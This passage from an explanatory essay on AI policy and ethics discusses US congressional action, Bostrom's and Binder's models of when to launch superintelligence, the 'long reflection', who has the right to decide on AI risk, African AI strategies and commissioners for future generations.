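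Fear of China, rather than warnings of catastrophe, moved lawmakers. Johnson had cited that fear in September as a reason not to regulate AI models, but in November it became a reason to regulate chips. Senator Mark Warner said in September that "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). The same report notes that Congress did act quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. In both, people were already losing their savings or their lives, and presidents and congressional leaders of both parties wanted a law.

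Warnings may still have had some effect. The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the companies' public alarm probably played a part. The accord may also have reduced pressure for a law by giving the administration an action to cite. Warnings may have influenced the election too, but this can't be determined from the exit poll, which grouped AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity bills and water. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres.

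In the new Congress, most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and to override him they would need about 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In the earlier example, the window for a limit on training would already have closed by January 2029 if algorithms improved tenfold a year. Supporters of a law can try to attach it to a bill Trump wants to sign, as the sponsors of the chip measures have done.

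Committees can act sooner because they don't need the president's signature to demand documents or call witnesses. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. As of December 2026 this is only a request, but the same members can issue subpoenas from January 2027.

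## What moral choices does the pace of development raise?

Deciding how fast AI should be developed requires weighing people who are dying now against people who haven't been born, and choosing which large questions can wait. These choices would remain even if AI companies reported every safety incident to Congress. It is also unclear who has the right to make them for everyone else.

### People alive now and people to come

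About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human aims might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should be willing to wait for it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient can postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it, but may die of the disease first.

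Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average person's expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, which holds for any *x* below 97%.

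In his main model people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *S* be a person's chance of surviving until the launch, and *R* the chance that the launch kills everyone. The expected number of years left is then

*E* = 40 × (1 − *S*) + 1,400 × *S* × (1 − *R*)

Suppose *R* would be 50% today and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 9.4 years.

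| Launch | Chance of dying before the launch | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 39% | 6% | 813 |
| After 50 years | 71% | 0.3% | 429 |
| Never | 100% | 0% | 40 |

The first year of waiting reduces the risk from 50% to 45%, which improves a person's chance of surviving the launch by a tenth, but 2.5% of the population dies during that year. After 9.4 years, another year of research would improve the chance of survival by only a little over 2%, which is roughly the share of the population that dies of ordinary causes in a year.

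In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is shorter when the starting risk is lower. It is eight months at a starting risk of 20%, and at 5% the best choice is to launch at once. The best wait is also shorter when research reduces the risk slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best because waiting achieves so little.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI and slowly through its deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for about 1.3 years once AGI arrives. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work into military programmes or turning into a permanent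 ban.

By the same formula, the best launch date for a person depends on how long they have left to live. Someone with ten years left should want the launch in about four months, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

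Much of this depends on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would be 33%, and the best wait in the example would be 19.5 years. In the model, everybody also gets the full benefit on launch day, although new treatments would take time to test and distribute. Effective treatments for ageing might arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify waiting far longer, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

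The treatment of risk is just as open to dispute. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, people should launch at once even if the risk is 95% and research can't reduce it, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life equals 70 years on average. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people asked to accept such a gamble would find the idea crazy. Bostrom also presents versions in which people care less about distant years and value each extra year less than the one before. In those versions, people should never launch under those conditions.

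In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit raised the broader objection that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a sum of healthy years leaves out such wishes. Another participant argued that any earlier generation that reasoned from such a sum would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view complete, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible position and is therefore worth working out separately.

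### When future generations count fully

Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, though he points to his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, an extra percentage point of extinction risk removes ten million expected years, while a decade's delay loses ten. On this view, the main reason not to wait forever is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime.

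*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances those two dangers. If *s* is the yearly rate of extinction from other causes and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches AGI when the risk from AI has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*). Ord's estimates put the risk from everything except AI at roughly 7% a century, so *s* is about 0.07% a year. The table compares the two views for a starting risk of 50%.

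| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About 200 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | About 41 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | About 9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | About 3 years |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow. At 1% a year, people who care only about the living should launch today, while people who care about the whole future should leave the launch to their distant descendants. At 10% a year, a launch timed for humanity's survival would come after about 64% of the people now alive had died. Faster safety research therefore also reduces the moral conflict.

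The case for long waits assumes that research continues at the same rate for decades and that success removes the other dangers. Thorstad's model implies that preventing extinction this century would be worth far less if the danger never ended. Even on the longer view, the best launch carries some risk. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and he expected selfish actors to accept more risk.

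The arithmetic depends on whom people can wrong, which philosophers dispute. A woman with cancer loses something if others delay a cure. Some philosophers think possible people have no comparable claim, because a person who is never born loses nothing. Those who give future generations full weight reply that extinction would be a terrible loss even if everyone alive died peacefully, and most people seem to agree that something valuable would be gone.

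Future people can together outweigh everyone alive today even if each of them counts for very little. If civilisation lasted a billion years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about a hundred million billion people would live in it. If each counted a millionth as much as a living person, they would still outweigh the living by about 12 to 1. Anyone who wants the living to matter much has to reject simply adding up everyone's weight, for instance by holding that people have special duties to those who already exist.

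### Should humanity postpone its largest decisions?

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to take its time over the questions that matter most. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend as long as necessary, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. It would take irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies or replacing human beings with digital minds, only after this "long reflection."

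The first argument for waiting is that people have often been wrong about morality. If MacAskill's well-educated European of 1600 had written a permanent constitution for the galaxy, it would probably have allowed slavery. There is no good reason to think that people in 2026 have stopped making serious moral mistakes. The future would also lose very little from delay. Each year, the expansion of the universe makes roughly one in five billion reachable galaxies unreachable, so spending 10,000 years thinking first would lose about two millionths of them.

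The long reflection need not delay medicine. If people had a superintelligence they could trust, they could use it to cure diseases and still hold off on settling space, and some people alive today might live long enough to take part in the reflection. But a superintelligence powerful enough to cure ageing might also be able to determine the future by itself, in which case launching it would be the irreversible step.

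Critics doubt that so many people could hold back for so long. Suppose ten groups can send probes to other stars, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in any given year. A ban then has a 37% chance of lasting a century. With a hundred such groups, the chance is about one in 22,000. People would also go on inventing things, raising children and changing their minds in the meantime, so the world could become permanently committed to a future that nobody had chosen.

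MacAskill accepts much of this. In *What We Owe the Future* he doubts that anything like the long reflection will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate, with many societies trying different ways of living. People can also postpone a few steps without stopping everything else. This is more practical for steps that are easy to detect, and building an interstellar probe is far easier to notice than adopting a new religion.

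A ban that everyone must obey needs an enforcer, so Hanson considers the authority in charge of a long reflection the most likely source of permanent values. It would decide what counted as irreversible and could call any change it disliked a threat to the reflection. Supporters can answer that a few rivals could watch each other without a common ruler. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside its members' territorial claims and has lasted for more than sixty years without a world government. But Antarctica has never offered anyone much power, and countries would have far more to gain from breaking a treaty that covered other star systems.

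The last objection is that postponing is also a choice. While philosophers debated, those who held power would keep it, and any injustice in existing institutions would continue. The delay might also never end. Bostrom compares people who keep putting off the launch of superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, they think "not today" and set a new one. He adds that if the people in charge of the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group will find its own reasons to put it off.

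Ord could reply that a reversible injustice is still better than a permanent one, and that nobody has to suspend ordinary politics to postpone a few steps. That reply is convincing for settling distant galaxies, where waiting harms nobody. It is less convincing for the rights of digital minds, because if those minds are conscious, they could suffer in large numbers while people decided. A postponement is easier to defend if it covers a specific step and has an expiry date.

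### Who may decide?

The people who build AI understand it better than anyone else, and some of them believe that less careful rivals would take over if they stopped. Their expertise is a good reason to consult them, but neither it nor their worry about rivals gives them the right to risk other people's lives. A pilot can decide how to fly through a storm because the passengers chose to board, but people outside the AI industry never agreed to the risk. The builders also stand to gain money and fame that the rest of the world won't share.

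National governments have a better claim because many answer to voters and they can make companies obey. But they answer at most to their own citizens, while a failed launch would kill everyone. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, and together with China it has about 21%. Even a perfect agreement between the two would leave nearly four-fifths of those at risk without a say, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out.

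Häggström therefore wants the consent of everyone affected. He concedes that requiring it from every person would amount to a ban, so he asks for "a solid majority of the world's population". He thinks Bostrom's failure to mention consent shows a shockingly elitist mindset. Bostrom gave a partial answer in the discussion of his paper, where he said that working out the odds of surgery beforehand is helpful even though the patient makes the final decision. Bostrom also expects that whatever process decides the matter will not be the most legitimate one.

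A world vote would be hard to hold, since many governments don't hold honest elections. It would also be morally troubling, because a majority could expose a minority to death or deny dying people a cure. Consent is still a useful test of what companies are doing now. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), data from more than 2,700 AI researchers suggest that 38% to 51% of them see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control. A company that wanted the public's consent would have to tell people this and accept their decision if they refused.

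### Countries that build little AI

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) report in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but produces less than 0.5% of its machine learning and large language models. They read national AI strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. Every strategy strongly emphasized economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two countries, Nigeria and Morocco, and as low in six.

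The risks discussed in the documents were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs. The documents said little about the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight. Iluobe and Selvan find this omission understandable in governments short of money for schools and electricity, but they think it will be harmful. Rules and infrastructure are hard to change once in place, and other countries are writing the rules now. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. AI tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions, partly because Africa has so many languages.

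The ratings are two readers' judgements, and speeches show what leaders want to say publicly rather than what their officials do. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, scored fairly high on safety, while its speeches scored low. A government with no leading AI companies may also say little about controlling them because it has no power over them. Its silence would then be as much a result of its lack of influence as a cause.

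African leaders who emphasise growth may also be making a defensible choice. Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, said "Our slumber worries me more than AI", which fits Bostrom's point that people with shorter and poorer lives have more to gain from speed. But those people gain only if the benefits reach them. In Bostrom's now-or-never choice, a person with a one in fifty chance of receiving the new medicine should accept at most a 40% risk, compared with 97% for someone certain to get it. Poorer countries therefore have reason to bargain before anyone launches over who receives the benefits, while the leading countries may still want their support.

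### Who speaks for people who don't exist yet?

Future people can't vote, consent or complain, yet they may have more at stake than anyone now alive. Several countries have appointed someone to speak for them. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to check whether they do. The commissioner can review their work and publish recommendations, to which public bodies must respond publicly, but cannot block a decision.

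The office's best-known success is the cancellation of a relief motorway for the M4 near Newport, which would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is impossible to tell how much Howe influenced the decision. A planning inspector had recommended the road, but her office had at least given the government a public argument for refusing it.

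Offices with more power have not lasted as well. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could delay a vote. It appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006. In 2008 Hungary created an independent commissioner who could investigate environmental complaints, but in 2012 it reduced the post to a deputy of the general ombudsman. Three offices are too few to establish a rule, but politicians have an obvious motive to remove an official who can obstruct them on behalf of people who cannot vote.

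A representative of future generations also cannot ask them what they want. The representative can fairly safely assume that later generations would like clean air when the issue is motorways or forests. Their wishes about AI are harder to guess, because future people might be grateful for an early cure for ageing or might never exist because of it. An official who used Binder's formula and assumed that safety research was slow would ask for a delay of two centuries, while one who expected other catastrophes soon would ask for a much shorter delay. Such an official could more usefully insist that a government publish its estimates of the risks from AI and from other catastrophes before it decides, since neither estimate depends on knowing what future people will want.
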